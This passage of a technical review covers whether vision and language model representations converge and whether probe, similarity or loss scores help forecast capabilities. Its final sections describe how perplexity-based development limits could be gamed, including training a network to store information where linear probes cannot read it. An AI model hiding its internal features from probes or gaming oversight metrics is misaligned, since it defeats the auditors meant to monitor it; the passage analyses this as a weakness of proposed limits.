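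Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. The original hypothesis implies the new one, because two networks with the same distances between inputs would also have the same neighbours. But networks can have the same neighbours and different distances, so the new hypothesis does not imply the original.

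"Refinement" is a fair description, because the original evidence still holds after calibration for width and depth. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that this evidence was limited to neighbour overlap. Calibration weakens only the case for the larger claim that models converge on one complete geometry.

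## Does the similarity trend hold for newer models and larger samples?

The 2024 trend holds only partly for newer language models, and in larger samples it holds only for coarse agreement between vision and language. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the original measurement on many more language models, then looked for each item's neighbours among millions of items instead of 1,024.

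### Extending the old line to newer models

Koepke and colleagues evaluated 55 language models: the 19 studied by Huh and colleagues and 36 others, mostly newer, such as Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS. They kept the original images, captions and scoring procedure. For each benchmark, they fitted a straight line to the 19 older models, predicting similarity to the vision model DINOv2 from the benchmark score. They then used that line to predict the newer models' similarity to DINOv2. A negative $R^2$ means that the line's predictions were less accurate than using the newer models' average similarity for every model.

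| Benchmark | What it tests | 19 older models (fit) | 36 newer models | Newer base models only | Newer post-trained models only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | sensible continuations | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.23 | −1.11 |
| Wikitext | text prediction | 0.73 | 0.49 | −0.27 | −0.48 |
| ARC | science questions | 0.70 | −0.58 | −1.34 | −3.61 |
| MMLU | general knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 | −1.80 | −4.55 |
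| LogiQA2 | logical reasoning | 0.43 | −1.41 | −3.16 | −12.54 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 0.34 | −1.75 | −5.11 | −11.01 |

The trend among the original 19 models does not extend to newer models on any of the four tests of reasoning and knowledge. Newer models that outscore Llama-3-70B, the strongest of the 19, are no more similar to DINOv2 than it is. The result on ARC is the most informative, because a line fitted the older models well there. On GSM8K, the line explained only a third of the variance among the older models, so it was unlikely to extrapolate to newer ones.

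Similarity can still be rising when $R^2$ is negative. Suppose the line predicts 0.20, 0.22 and 0.24 for three new models, and their measured similarities are 0.15, 0.16 and 0.17. Similarity still rises with capability, but $R^2$ is −54. A line that is too high or too steep can make $R^2$ negative, and so can a plateau in similarity. Benchmark scores may also mean something different for newer models. If developers now train on more mathematics and exam questions, scores can rise without any change in how a model represents captions. Koepke and colleagues' plots suggest a plateau, but the $R^2$ values alone can't establish one.

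The better results on HellaSwag and Wikitext are also less reliable than they look. Recent models increasingly score near the top of both benchmarks, so these benchmarks separate the strongest models poorly. The $R^2$ also becomes negative when Koepke and colleagues test base models and post-trained models (those tuned to follow instructions or to reason) separately. The separate tests cover 45 models in total, rather than the same 36 as the combined test, so the results aren't strictly comparable. Still, the positive values in the combined test may partly reflect a difference between the two kinds of model rather than a trend within either. On the other benchmarks, the trend fails even for base models alone, so post-training can't explain those failures.

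The line also fails to predict the newer models' similarity when it is measured with calibrated RSA or calibrated CKA, with a negative $R^2$ on all six benchmarks. CKA had little trend to extend, since the line explained at most 32% of its variance among the older models. RSA had a clearer trend among those models, with the line explaining 60% of its variance for HellaSwag and 69% for Wikitext. Gröger and colleagues' study did not include this RSA check, which shows that at least one score covering all pairs of inputs kept a clear trend after calibration, but only among the older models.

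All these comparisons vary the language model and hold the vision model, DINOv2, fixed. If DINOv2 limits the score, better language models can't raise it. Koepke and colleagues tried four sizes of DINOv2 and found the same levelling-off with each, so the vision model's size is probably not the cause. All four share a training recipe, though, and nobody appears to have repeated the test with vision and language models that improve together.

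### Why a larger sample tests finer agreement

The second test kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries but drew each network's neighbours from a larger pool of up to a million Wikipedia items or 15 million images and captions from the web. Koepke and colleagues first removed near-duplicates, because these would have made agreement easy. For DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B, the score with $k=10$ fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. With $k=1$ it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

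Ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of 1,024 items but the nearest 0.00007% of 15 million. If 1% of images show cars, a vision model and a language model might both place cars near other cars, but the vision model might group them by pose and the language model by make. The two models would then share most of a car's ten nearest neighbours in the small sample, which has only about ten cars, but few in the large one, which has about 150,000.

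- In a pool of 1,000 there are about ten cars. Both networks pick nearly the same neighbours for each car, because there are no other cars to pick, and the score is close to 1.
- In a pool of a million there are 10,000 cars. If pose and make are unrelated, two sets of ten cars share 0.01 neighbours on average, and the score is 0.001.
- If $k$ rises to 10,000, both networks pick all the cars again, and the score returns to about 1.

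The networks are the same in all three cases. With few items, the score measures whether they group similar items together in the same way, while with many items and a fixed $k$, it also measures whether they order the items within each group similarly.

The measured similarities fit this account. The nearest caption to a query had an average cosine similarity of only 0.50 in the small pool and 0.76 in the pool of a million, where 1 means the same direction. For images, the average rose from 0.80 to 0.91. Many "neighbours" among the 1,024 items were therefore just the least unrelated items available.

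When Koepke and colleagues set $k$ to one hundredth of the pool, the similarity score stayed stable across pool sizes. With this setting, stronger language models were more similar to DINOv2 in the pool of a million, but the trend disappeared with $k=10$.

Pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data keep much more of their fine-grained agreement as the pool grows than vision-language pairs do. The score with $k=1$ stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for two sizes of OpenLLaMA and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two sizes of DINOv2. These pairs set a high standard for comparison because the two models in each share a training recipe. DINOv2 and the vision half of CLIP have different recipes and scored lower. But no same-modality pair lost more than half its score, while the vision-language score with $k=1$ fell about fiftyfold. The vision-language score still fell with new layers chosen for each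 pool size, with other models, and with descriptions of about 500 words in place of the captions.

Fine-grained agreement between vision and language is small but far above chance. If two unrelated networks each chose 10 neighbours from 15 million, their expected overlap would be less than one in a million, so 0.008 is about 12,000 times chance. The original 0.135 was only 14 times chance. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so an overlap of about 1% still counts against a single shared representation. That is right as a test of the strong hypothesis, but it does not make the remaining overlap meaningless.

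These results change how to interpret the neighbour agreement that remains after null calibration. Calibration subtracts the agreement expected by chance but does not change the neighbourhood size. Gröger and colleagues also used small samples and small $k$, so most of what they call local agreement concerns broad categories. The same limit applies to the spanning trees of You and colleagues, which connect the same 1,024 items.

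### One image, many captions

The original test also gave every image exactly one caption, although real images and captions rarely match one to one. Koepke and colleagues relaxed this by using up to 12 synthetic images for each text prompt and, separately, up to 11 generated captions for each image. The score with $k=10$ fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added images and from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions.

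This drop comes from the score, not the networks. An image's nearest neighbours become the other images of the same prompt, while a prompt's nearest neighbours are still other prompts. CKA and RSA on the same activations barely changed. With added images, for example, CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66.

Averaging over extra captions has the opposite effect, so measurements that use a single caption considerably understate the agreement between models. In *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, Kutlu (2026) treats each caption as a noisy description of a scene and averages a language model's activations over several captions of it. For Pythia-6.9B and the largest DINOv2, the ten-neighbour overlap rose from 0.118 with one caption to 0.211 with five. On short video clips, it rose from 0.038 with one caption to 0.154 with 20.

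### How far below the ceiling?

A cross-modal similarity score is hard to interpret unless we know how similar two good models of the same modality are. Koepke and colleagues made this comparison on labelled photographs from ImageNet, with captions written by Google's Gemini that could run to 1,000 words or more. They compared DINOv2 with 12 language models and calibrated every score. Vision-language pairs reached 83% to 92% of the vision-vision level on CKA, but only 51% to 58% on RSA.

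CKA is higher because the directions of greatest variation dominate it. To locate the disagreement, Koepke and colleagues kept only the strongest directions in each network, then added the others back step by step. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B, RSA peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 with all of them, while CKA fell by only 0.01. Each network's own ordering of distances depends on the weaker directions, so they are not noise. They seem to contain structure that the two networks arrange differently.

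Relative to the similarity between vision models, vision and language models agree about as well within ImageNet classes as between them. Within single classes, vision-language RSA was 77% to 85% of the level between vision models. Between class averages, it was 0.79, or 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. This test gives weaker evidence for coarse agreement and fine disagreement than the tests with larger pools and fewer directions.

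The ceiling also depends on which models are compared. The RSA between vision models from one family was about 0.95, but between DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 it was only 0.82. Kutlu found a CKA of about 0.12 between the largest DINOv2 and MAE, a vision model trained to fill in hidden parts of images. The CKA between the same DINOv2 and Pythia-6.9B was much higher, at 0.41, when Pythia was given single captions.

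An uncorrected similarity score between language models given the same caption is also not a fair ceiling for comparing images with captions, because the score partly reflects the caption's incidental wording. In Kutlu's data, the median CKA between language models was 0.57 when they were given the same caption and 0.19 with different captions of the same image. Correcting for caption noise raised the second figure to 0.87, so their representations of the same scene are closely aligned.

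### Across clusters and within them

*Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone* gives further evidence that the shared structure is coarse. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether a computer could match images to captions without seeing any matched pairs. Their method sorts each network's activations into 30 clusters and matches the two sets of cluster centres to maximise their CKA. After repeating this on many random samples, it finds a rotation that maps one set of activations onto the other, then refines the rotation.

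The score is the share of candidates that are closer to an item than its true partner is. Random matching gives 0.5 and a perfect match gives 0. The average over 21 pairs of vision and language models was 0.154, so the true partner typically ranked well above the middle but far from first. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million matched pairs, scored 0.0006. Matches made with the rotation often had the right kind of scene but the wrong details.

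Schnaus and colleagues then compared agreement at two levels of detail. They clustered images and captions jointly and measured similarity on sets of points taken either from the cluster centres or from inside one cluster. The sets were equal in size, so pool size did not confound the comparison. Agreement was much stronger across centres than within a cluster for both language models, both datasets and all four similarity scores they tried.

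However, the design favours the centres in two ways. The clusters come from both networks at once, which selects groupings that suit both. Each centre also averages many items, and Kutlu's results show that averaging alone raises agreement by removing noise from individual captions. Some of the difference may therefore come from less noisy measurement rather than coarser structure.

Other tests in the study, which do not use cluster averages, support the same conclusion. Ten principal components captured most of the agreement on three of the four scores, but it took about 100 to do so on the neighbour score. Exact similarities among very close or very distant items added little.

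### Complete, capped or no longer tied to capability?

Similarity could level off because the representations have fully converged, because captions lack information that images contain, or because further gains in capability do not depend on the structure they share.

Vision and language models have clearly not converged completely. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared DINOv3 with Qwen3-8B on the original 1,024 items and found a best neighbour score of 0.143, while a pair of vision models reached 0.538 on the same items. The data partly explain the low score, because even CLIP's image and text encoders, which were trained to match, scored only 0.199 on these items. Even so, the newer language models had room to improve.

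Missing information in the captions explains more, since longer captions for the original items raised RSA from 0.48 to 0.64 and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82. The original Wikipedia captions are so short and noisy that they even reduced agreement between language models. Herbst and colleagues also found a clearer capability trend with better captions when they compared 21 old and new language models with DINOv3. The correlation between MMLU score and similarity was 0.46 on the Wikipedia items and 0.66 on DOCCI, a set of photographs with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after they shortened the DOCCI captions to a tenth of their length, so clean content seems to matter more than length.

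This is good evidence that the link with capability persists, but it doesn't disprove the plateau. With 21 models, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.46 is roughly 0.04 to 0.74, which includes 0.66. The sample also contains older, weaker models such as BLOOMZ, and a correlation across the whole range can be high even if the strongest models no longer differ. Herbst and colleagues did not fit a line to old models and test it on new ones.

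Missing information doesn't explain the whole gap either. Koepke and colleagues found that similarity stopped rising once captions reached 100 to 250 words, when it was still well below the same-modality level on RSA. Adding more words of the same kind therefore won't close the gap, though even long captions may omit information that a vision model uses, such as exact texture or layout.

Kutlu's correction for caption noise leads to a similar conclusion. It splits observed CKA into three factors:

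$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{observed}} = \mathrm{CKA}^{*} \times A_{\text{image}} \times A_{\text{text}}.$$

Here $\mathrm{CKA}^{*}$ is the similarity between the two networks' average representations of each scene. Each $A$ is a reliability between 0 and 1, which is low when a network's activations vary a lot between descriptions of the same scene. For Pythia-6.9B on photographs, $A_{\text{image}}$ is 1 and $A_{\text{text}}$ is 0.606, so the correction raises the observed similarity from 0.407 to 0.672. This nearly closes the gap with the best vision model from another family, which scored 0.679 with the same DINOv2. On video clips, a clear gap remains, at 0.546 against 0.684. The video result is better supported, because the method predicted the effect of averaging up to 18 captions to within 0.004 on average for video, but failed the precision test that Kutlu had set in advance for photographs.

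The same correction changes the trend with size. From Pythia-160M to Pythia-6.9B, observed CKA on photographs fell from 0.438 to 0.407 and reliability fell from 0.669 to 0.606, but corrected similarity rose slightly, from 0.655 to 0.672. The larger models apparently respond more to the wording of a caption, which hides a small gain in how similarly the networks represent the scene. On video clips, corrected similarity was flat. In the BLOOM family, observed CKA on photographs was higher in the larger models overall, but about two thirds of that increase came from reliability. Raw similarity can therefore rise or fall with model size even when corrected similarity changes little.

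The link between similarity and capability also depends on which capability is measured and how the model was trained. In Herbst and colleagues' data, similarity on DOCCI correlated with ARC scores at 0.73 but not significantly with GSM8K scores. They suggest that factual knowledge overlaps with what vision models learn and that arithmetic does not. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, trained a text encoder with 109 million parameters to give similar representations to different texts about the same scene. Its similarity to DINOv2 on the original 1,024 items was 0.184, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, which is about 660 times larger. When both methods were trained on the same collection of web texts, theirs needed 21.6 million samples to reach the similarity that next-token prediction reached with 900 million.

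The small encoder only turns text into vectors, so its lead can't come from greater skill at reasoning or mathematics. Training a model to recognize what two descriptions have in common can raise similarity even if the model lacks the general abilities of a large language model. Among models that learn by predicting the next token, similarity may still track knowledge of the visible world. The plateau on the original items then has two likely causes: poor captions limit the score, and much of what newer models have gained, such as skill at mathematics, has little to do with how they arrange descriptions of pictures. How much each cause contributes is unknown, because no study has yet applied Koepke and colleagues' extrapolation test to clean captions.

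## Do these measures tell a forecaster anything that loss and benchmarks do not?

Loss misses much of what later stages of training add to a model, so a new measure could help forecasters, but nothing yet shows that probe or similarity scores capture what loss misses. The evidence is indirect because the standard forecasting models use compute, loss and benchmark scores, and none includes a probe or similarity score.

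### Added predictive value

A probe or similarity score adds information for a forecaster if it improves forecasts of a later capability that already use a model's parameter count, training data, loss and benchmark scores. A high correlation with capability is not enough, since loss has one too. A forecaster can test this by fitting forecasts with and without the measure to weaker models and comparing their errors on stronger ones.

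If probe error correlates at 0.9 with loss across a set of models, loss accounts for $0.9^2 = 81\%$ of the variance in probe error. The remaining 19% includes measurement noise as well as any new information. In a regression that includes both, the uncertainty in the probe's coefficient is $1/\sqrt{0.19} \approx 2.3$ times as large as it would be if the two were uncorrelated, so a forecaster would need about five times as many models to get the same precision. An overlap of this size is realistic for similarity. Among the 19 older models that Koepke and colleagues used, text-prediction scores alone explained 73% of the variance in similarity to DINOv2.

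The available samples are small for testing whether probe scores add information beyond loss. Suppose a probe score and a capability still correlate at 0.3 after controlling for loss. A standard significance test on 30 independent models would detect this correlation only about a third of the time, and it would need about 86 models to detect it 80% of the time. Models in the same family are not independent, so 30 models from six families provide less evidence than 30 independent ones.

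Even a significant result could mislead a forecaster into thinking that probe error measures something loss does not. Suppose loss and probe error are both noisy measures of one underlying quality, each correlates with it at 0.95, and capability depends on this quality alone. Loss then explains 90% of the variance in capability, and loss and probe error together explain 95%. Adding probe error improves the forecast, which may be useful, but a second measurement of loss on different text would improve it too.

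### The standard that benchmarks set

The method to beat is that of Ruan and colleagues, who forecast a hard task from averages of easier benchmarks. If $E_m$ is model $m$'s error on the hard task, they fit

$$\sigma^{-1}(E_m) \approx \beta^\top S_m + \alpha, \qquad S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f .$$

Here $\sigma^{-1}$ turns the error into log-odds, so the forecast follows an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. $S_m$ contains the model's three benchmark averages, which roughly represent general ability, reasoning and programming. $C_m$ is training compute. The constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ differ between families, but $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are shared, so one curve can be fitted to all the models.

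Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B, then forecast 30 stronger ones. The tasks included three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, which earlier researchers had called emergent because performance seemed to jump unpredictably at some scale. The benchmark averages often predicted where performance would start to rise sharply, even when the fitted models did only slightly better than guessing. Forecasts from training compute were much worse. To keep the arithmetic tasks from being trivial to forecast, they removed a mathematics benchmark from the averages and fitted only models with at most a quarter of the usual compute limit. They published their curves in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama-3.1-405B, again with good results.

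Forecasters can already use ordinary benchmark averages to predict jumps in some abilities, which weakens one of the main reasons for wanting an internal measure. That reason is that similarity to vision models rises smoothly while scores on school mathematics jump, which suggests that a smooth quantity inside the network might help predict the jump. Benchmark averages are also easier to get. Ruan and colleagues kept most of their forecasting accuracy with 12 well-chosen models, and they could include GPT-4, whose activations outsiders cannot probe.

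To test a probe score against this standard, a forecaster would add one term, $\gamma x_m$, where $x_m$ is the score. The score adds value if this term lowers the squared error on the 30 stronger models. That is possible even though probe error falls at a different rate in each family, because benchmark ability also rises at a different rate in each family. If ability rose faster in families where probe error fell faster, probe error could help to compare families. Wu and Wei's 20 models would be enough for a first look but too few for a firm answer.

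*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that the leading benchmark average is largely a proxy for model size, and that using it to measure ability worsens forecasts of unfamiliar tasks. The thesis instead uses a statistical model in which size influences a few underlying abilities, and these produce the benchmark scores with some measurement error. Fitted to public leaderboard results, this model predicted held-out benchmarks more accurately than Ruan and colleagues' method did. A probe score that rises mainly because models get larger would duplicate what the size term already provides. A useful test would therefore check whether models with unusually good probe scores for their size are also unusually capable for their size.

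### What loss leaves out

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed loss itself as a common yardstick. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published loss figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token of a text, take the probability $p_t$ that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

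$$\ell = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t .$$

This is the log-perplexity, another name for the loss, and perplexity is $e^{\ell}$. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its log-perplexity is 0.77 and its perplexity is 2.15.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's forecast that "further transformative capabilities" will come at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. At that level, the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gives to the correct next tokens is about one half. Pachocki admits he does not know what those capabilities will be. Loss can thus suggest that a change is coming without indicating which abilities will improve.

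The trend in loss isn't steady over time either. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on a fixed set of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the new rate, two years' progress at the old rate takes less than four months. Extrapolating the trend from 2022 to 2025 would have badly underestimated later progress. The break may reflect faster growth in compute or better methods rather than a change in how loss depends on them. Raschka would like to see the same figures plotted against training compute, which would help to settle this.

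In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an "excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, when it learns to predict text. But loss doesn't depend on the next stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for things such as solving problems and writing working code.

Models with similar loss can differ widely in capability. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A model with lower loss can also score lower. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), reports Kaplan's example of GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As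 Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Most of the progress in those years therefore came from later training.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much open-weight models improve in ways that loss does not measure. It covers 19 reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. A regression predicts each finished model's capability from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity. Capability is a score on a scale published by the research group Epoch AI, which also makes simple forecasts by extrapolating the scale's trend. The two predictors explain 90% of the variance in capability. At a fixed log-perplexity, models gained 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), about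 half as much as the best open-weight models gained overall.

Ivanov's regression tests whether release date adds predictive value, and the same test could be applied to a probe score. Date adds a lot, but it is a poor explanation because it stands in for every improvement that developers made outside pretraining. A probe or similarity score would be more informative if it could replace the date. But with only 19 models, a third predictor would have to raise $R^2$ from 0.90 to about 0.92 to be statistically significant in a standard test. Only a fairly strong measure would do this, because so little variance remains.

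Later training affects probe error in at least one model family. The assistant versions of Qwen2.5 had lower probe error than Wu and Wei's laws for the base models predicted. It is unknown whether probe error falls most in the models that gain the most ability. The evidence for similarity is less encouraging. The line fitted to older models failed to predict newer models' similarity from their scores in mathematics and reasoning, which are among the abilities that reinforcement learning improves.

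Loss is also an imperfect guide within pretraining, because it depends on how confident a model is as well as how often it is right. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one. On a task with two possible answers, for example, one model might always give the correct answer a probability of 0.51, so it is always right and has a log-perplexity of 0.67. Another might give the correct answer a probability of 0.99 in nine cases out of ten and 0.1 in the tenth, so it is right only 90% of the time but has a lower log-perplexity of 0.24.

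### Does information become decodable before models use it?

Pachocki leaves open the question of which abilities will come next. A probe for a specific variable could help answer it if the variable becomes decodable well before the model can use it. Researchers can test this with checkpoints, which are copies of a model that its developers saved at different points in training.

Ravulapalli and Chadha found that their probes became accurate only in Pythia models with at least 1 billion parameters. They gave each model a list of names with a task assigned to each, then some unrelated text, and then asked for one name's task. With six names, picking one of the listed tasks at random would be correct 17% of the time.

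In Pythia-1.4B, the accuracy of a probe and the accuracy of the model's own answers began to improve at about the same time in training. The probe, on a layer chosen with separate data, rose from 26% to 97% over training, while the answers reached 61%. The training steps at which the two began to rise differed by a factor of about 1.15 (interval 0.79 to 1.63), so neither clearly led. The probe may have led earlier, because its accuracy was already above 17% at the first checkpoint. The gap in accuracy between the probe and the answers grew by about 18 points for each tenfold increase in training. At the last checkpoint, the probe identified the right task in 95% of the cases that the model got wrong.

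A model's output includes a score for every candidate answer, and those scores can contain useful information even when the top answer is wrong. So this gap doesn't necessarily mean the model has knowledge that only a probe can reveal. In a simple example from Ravulapalli and Chadha, a model always scores answer A at 0, and scores answer B at −1 when B is correct and −2 when it isn't. The model always answers A and is wrong half the time, but anyone can tell from B's score which answer is right.

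They tested whether something similar happens in Pythia-1.4B by training a second decoder on the model's output scores for 25 candidate tasks. Late in training, on questions the model had answered wrongly, this decoder was right 18% of the time, compared with 14% for a decoder of the final activations. The difference in their overall prediction error was indistinguishable from zero. The test used only 20 training examples per task and new wording in the test prompts, so it could easily have missed a real advantage for the activations. Still, it makes sense for a forecaster to try the output scores first, because they are easier to collect and a rising probability for the right answer can give the same early signal.

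Probes may be more useful for forecasting the effects of instruction tuning. Ravulapalli and Chadha also tested OLMo-2-7B before and after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. The base model answered 52% of the questions correctly, and the tuned model 86%. A probe on the base model was 79% accurate, so it would have forecast the tuned model's performance much better than the base model's own answers. This is a single comparison from a study that wasn't designed to test forecasting, but it suggests that probes, unlike loss, could be used to estimate how much ability further training could bring out.

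Over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on programming tasks, OLMo-3-7B's output accuracy with ten names fell from 59% to 51%, while the accuracy of a probe refitted at each checkpoint showed no trend. In another measurement from the same study, however, the refitted probe's accuracy did fall, from 86% to 79%. Together, these results suggest only that a model's output can get worse without an equally clear change in probe accuracy.

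A different task produced a long, clear lead. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026), the model reads nine numbered sentences while the researchers add a large vector to its activations for one of them. They then ask the model which sentence they altered, and train a linear probe to identify that sentence from the activation where the answer would begin. For OLMo 3 32B, with the vector added after the first layer, the results were as follows.

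| Point in training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | not given |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The model trained on trillions of tokens, so the probe was nearly perfect within the first 1% of training, when the model's own accuracy was still near chance (11.1%).

This long lead is of little use for forecasting. Between the last two rows, the model went from guessing to nearly 90% correct while the probe gained less than a point, so the probe's score didn't indicate when the answers would improve. It also didn't indicate how much they would improve. When Rubin and colleagues altered a later layer instead, the released model answered only 37.7% correctly, although a probe still scored 83.1%.

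Part of the probe's early success comes from the network's design. Attention carries traces of the altered sentence to later tokens even when the weights are random, so a probe could beat chance before the model was trained. The comparison also favours the probe because it learned from 288 labelled examples, while the model had to infer what "altered" meant from the prompt without any. Rubin and colleagues also chose this setting after looking at many others, partly because the released model answered best there.

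Decoding therefore leads output by a wide margin on one task but not measurably on another. Ravulapalli and Chadha cite further work, including a study by Billa, in which information was decodable before the model's behaviour reflected it. To use a lead, a forecaster would need to know how long it usually lasts and how often the ability follows. Sometimes the ability cannot follow, as in the one-layer Othello network, which has a decodable board but no later layer to use it.

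### When a measure becomes a target

Once developers know that others will judge their models by a measure, they have a reason to optimise it directly. This is easy with probes, because a developer can add the probe's error to the training loss.

Zahorodnii (2025), in *Improving World Models Using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, did this to improve the network and not to game a test. The networks were small recurrent ones, which process a sequence one step at a time, and they learned to predict what a simulated bird would sense next in the video game Flappy Bird. The bird senses only its distance to the nearest obstacle in 180 directions. The training loss was

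$$L = P + \lambda \sum_{t} \lVert y_t - V h_t \rVert^2 ,$$

where $P$ is the prediction error, $h_t$ the network's activation at time $t$, and $y_t$ the true values of three features: the bird's height, vertical speed and angle. The matrix $V$ is a linear probe, and $\lambda$ sets how much its error counts.

As $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 64, the networks also got better at their original prediction task. At $\lambda = 64$, a network did about as well as one twice its size trained without the probe term. The curve of prediction error against size had the same slope but was lower throughout. Features not in the loss also became easier to decode. Training on prediction alone had not made those features any easier to decode than they were in a random network.

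This partly supports probe scores, because a more readable representation came with better predictions. But the prediction loss also improved, so a forecaster who knew the loss would already have seen the gain. Probe training also changes the relationship between size and probe score that a forecaster would have fitted to ordinary networks. Nor does it always help. Balogh and Jelasity's chess networks learned a perfectly decodable board this way but were no harder to trick into illegal moves. Probe training can therefore raise a probe score with or without improving ability. Training can raise similarity scores in the same way, as it did for Balestriero and LeCun's small text encoder.

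Under the proposed limits on AI development, developers would have the opposite incentive. Pachocki suggests they commit not to cross certain levels, based on perplexity and other measurements, until methods for understanding and monitoring AI have reached agreed milestones. A developer near a limit would want its loss to look worse. According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan thinks changes to training could do this at almost no cost and without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover expect auditors to catch such a crude trick, and worry more about subtle changes that might be legitimate, such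 as a new tokenizer or a different training objective.

Loss per token can mislead even when nobody is gaming it, because it depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models assign a passage the same probability, with a negative logarithm of 12. The model that splits the passage into 10 tokens has a log-perplexity of 1.2, and the one that splits it into 15 has 0.8. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which would make Anthropic's models look closer to a shared limit. Dividing by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens fixes this, and Ivanov made a similar correction.

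A probe score partly avoids the tokenizer problem because it can be computed on the same labelled statements in every model, but training could lower it as easily as raise it. Reversing the sign of $\lambda$ in Zahorodnii's formula would penalise a network for keeping a feature linearly readable. The network might then store the same information in a form a linear probe cannot read, and a limit based on the probe would miss it.

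Ordinary training also makes an old probe less accurate. During OLMo-3-7B's reinforcement learning on code, a probe fitted to the starting model and left unchanged fell from 86% to 71%, about twice as large a drop as the refitted probe showed in the same measurement. An auditor who reused an old probe could mistake the drop for a loss of information. Refitting the probe to each new model avoids this error, but requires labelled examples and access to that model's activations.
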